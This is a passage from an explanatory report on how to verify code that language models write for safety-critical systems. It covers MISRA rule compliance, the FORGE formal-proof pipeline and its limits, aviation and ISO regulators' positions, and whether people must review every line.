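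| One of the readers knows the surrounding code | Argued for, with some support from surveys |
| A model from another vendor reviews the change | Argued for, with indirect support from experiments on writing code |
| Quality assurance staff check that the team followed its process | Required |
| The team records the model's version and the prompt | Argued for |

The experiments in this table used ordinary or simulated software, and most of the code was written by people. They are reasonable grounds for choosing a verification step, but they don't show how many dangerous mistakes that step would catch in AI-generated code.

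### Coding rules as a check

Safety projects usually follow a published set of coding rules that ban error-prone constructs. MISRA publishes the best-known rules for C and C++. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked five free chatbots for a program implementing checksum algorithms that complied fully with MISRA C++. None of the programs, which were 52 to 69 lines long, complied. An analysis tool found between 13 and 67 violations in each.

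The violation counts are a poor guide to quality. DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations but did not compile. A single line of test data accounted for 12 of the 18 violations in ChatGPT's program. Only one violation of a mandatory rule was in the checksum routines, and ChatGPT corrected it when Umer pointed it out. The study used one prompt and models such as GPT-4o, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

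The newer results from the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO were mixed. The checker partly applied the company's own rules, so the results don't show how often current models break MISRA rules.

A team can fix most violations of this kind by running an established analysis tool and sending the code back to the model until it passes. The more serious problem is that a program can follow every rule and still contain the wrong limit.

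### How FORGE checks AI-written code

A formal proof can be a valuable independent check on a model's code, because a program that checks proofs is unlikely to have the same blind spots as a language model. Some researchers have asked models to write in languages designed for proof, but Wei and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models solved only about one of 161 problems in one such language, Lean. Newer models may do much better, but few industrial teams use these languages. FORGE lets the model write Java and works like this:

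1. The model writes a control program in a restricted form of Java. Each controller has named modes, such as "moving" and "turning", and one function that decides when to switch between them.
2. Ordinary tools compile the program, check its traceability links and reject forbidden constructs.
3. Conversion scripts extract a state machine from the program, meaning a list of its modes and the events and conditions that lead from one to another. They then generate input for three verification tools.
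4. The first tool, Dafny, checks each change of mode against conditions that must hold before and after it. FDR4 searches the whole state machine for deadlocks, in which the controller can no longer respond to anything, and for endless internal loops. Isabelle proves that every mode has a way to continue and that certain facts about the controller's data always hold.
5. If a check fails, FORGE finds the Java lines responsible and tells the model what to correct. The process then starts again.

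Wei and colleagues tried FORGE on a small ground robot, a robot that searches for gas leaks, and a controller that takes over an underwater vehicle to prevent collisions. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote each program five times. All 15 runs passed all three tools after two or three rounds. Checking took about 2 to 15 minutes per run, excluding the time the model spent writing.

None of the 30 programs generated in a single attempt without feedback passed the checks, but failing did not necessarily make a program dangerous. Eleven did not compile, and all ten for the ground robot contained a name that clashed with a reserved word.

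In a second, more informative comparison, the researchers let the model respond to compilation and conversion errors but hid the results of the three verification tools. All 15 programs failed at least one of the tools. Six failed only Dafny, two failed only Isabelle and none failed only FDR4, so a team that left out Dafny or Isabelle would have accepted some of these programs.

A failed proof can be harmless. The gas-detecting robot had a final mode in which it did nothing. Dafny and FDR4 accepted this, but Isabelle could not complete its proof until the model included an idle step, which made the robot no safer.

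### What the proofs leave out

FORGE generates Dafny's conditions from the Java program. If the requirement is to enter emergency mode below 700 rpm but the model writes 70, the generated condition will also contain 70, and the program will satisfy it. Dafny could still catch other mistakes, such as a higher-priority rule that sometimes prevents the switch to emergency mode. But the proofs mostly show that the program is consistent with itself, and they depend little on the requirement.

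FORGE automates much of the work done in the Darlington review by the group that described what the code did. Unlike that review, it has no separately written tables of requirements to compare the results with.

A user of FORGE also has to trust roughly 9,000 lines of conversion scripts. If a script misrepresents the Java program, the tools will verify something other than that program. Early scripts produced conditions that were always true, so the tools passed programs without proving anything useful about them. Wei and colleagues corrected the scripts and added a check for such conditions, but they have not shown that the extracted model always means the same as the Java. They accept that an engineer has to examine FORGE's evidence, and that certification also needs qualified tools, validated requirements and independence. They tested only one language model, on programs that suited their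 conversion tools.

A separately written specification would remove the main weakness, unless a model wrote that too. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) presents a system in which language models write both the high-level and the low-level requirements for airborne software. In the presentation *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026), an engineer at the software company Wind River, lists another use of AI, working out what existing code is for and writing requirements to match.

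The second use is risky if a team treats the result as evidence. Given the original `check_speed`, which replaced invalid speeds with the nearest limit, a model might write the requirement "limit the engine speed to between 800 and 6,000 rpm". The traceability links would be complete and a proof would succeed, but the code would still contain the original mistake.

People who understand the engine therefore have to approve the specification, so it must be in a form they can read. They can also test it by checking whether the result it gives for particular inputs, such as a broken cable, is what the engine needs. Or they can put a deliberate mistake into the program and see whether the proof fails. If the proof still succeeds when a limit of 700 is changed to 70, the specification does not cover that limit.

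### What regulators and standards bodies have said

Most official work on AI concerns models that run inside a product, for example to assist a pilot. It covers topics such as training data and how the model behaves in unfamiliar conditions. A `check_speed` function written by a language model is still ordinary code rather than an AI system, and much less guidance covers such code.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has come closest to a direct answer. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators in September, EASA (2026) said that AI tools may not need qualification if their output is "fully and independently verified". The paper recommends that an organisation relying on the output in safety-related work without such verification qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. DO-178C already treats conventional code generators in essentially the same way. The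 paper is a contribution to discussion, not a rule, and it does not mention code specifically.

EASA's larger documents are mainly about AI in operation. In June, EASA (2026) released the third issue of its AI concept paper for comment, extending it to systems that may run without a person present. Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* list "trustworthy AI tools" as a separate line of work for 2024 to 2027.

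The US FAA expected to issue a policy statement in late 2024. According to Urban Air Mobility News, the agency would have used it to tell applicants to disclose any use of AI in their systems or in developing documents, and to discuss certification early. It is unclear whether the FAA issued the statement. The FAA's *Generative AI Tools and Services* covers the agency's own staff and contractors, not code that applicants submit. A weaker source, the consultancy JDA Solutions' blog post *BWB and AI* (2026), reports that the FAA has no rule or circular for assessing an aircraft design produced with AI. JDA expects such designs to face the same requirements as any others.

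The FAA has been clearer about responsibility. Its AI roadmap, as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, makes the system designer and the AI developer responsible for meeting requirements, "not the AI itself". The roadmap covers AI in aircraft, but an applicant could hardly expect more leniency for ordinary code written by a model.

SAE and EUROCAE are preparing a joint aviation standard, ARP6983/ED-324, mainly for AI inside aeronautical systems. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the end of 2026 as the standard's planned publication date.

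The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have gone further towards covering AI as a developer's tool. According to ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), their 2024 technical report already covers AI used to design and develop safety functions, but it sets no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements and, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, will also cover AI used for verification. ELISA reports that the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Charrier advises keeping a human in the loop until a qualification standard covers AI tools.

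These statements don't show what the FDA (the US medical regulator) or rail and nuclear authorities will accept, or whether MISRA has addressed AI-written code. The main software standards for medicine and nuclear power, IEC 62304 and IEC 60880, are too old to contain rules written for today's AI models. A team in one of these industries should ask its regulator before replacing any human check.

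### Whether a person must read every line

The best reason for reading every line is that people can notice things nobody thought to specify. Tests, coding rules and proofs check what somebody specified in advance. In the worked example, the extra sensor reading passed every test, and the reviewer found it by asking why it was there.

Reading the code also ensures that someone on the team understands the program. When a fault appears in service, the team has to find and repair it without breaking something else. If nobody has read the code, they may have to rely on the model that made the mistake to explain and correct it. A similar concern about later changes led Canada's nuclear regulator to order the redesign at Darlington.

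One argument against requiring someone to read every line is that people read code poorly. In Fregnan's experiment, only about half of the participants found each planted defect. The requirement may therefore produce many signatures and little careful reading. It can do harm if managers cut other checks because they trust the signatures.

Aviation rules don't always require a person to read the code either, since qualifying a generator such as KCG can replace review of the code it generates. Automated checks can also be rerun after every change with little extra work, and fatigue doesn't affect them. Kirchner and Knoll therefore want engineers to work on specifications and tools instead of writing code by hand. Both sides could quote EASA in support, since "independently verified" does not specify whether a person has to do the verifying.

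Much of the disagreement depends on how complete the specification is, and an English requirement given to a language model is rarely as precise as a SCADE diagram given to KCG. Automated evidence is therefore not yet a good enough reason to stop reading Level A and B code. But if a reliable tool has ruled out deadlocks and broken coding rules, reviewers can spend their time on the requirement, the limits and anything in the code that nobody asked for.

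Reading every changed line is also not enough by itself, because the reviewer could still miss an omission, such as a forgotten update to the monitor. The test of the complete controller at 750 rpm would catch that omission.
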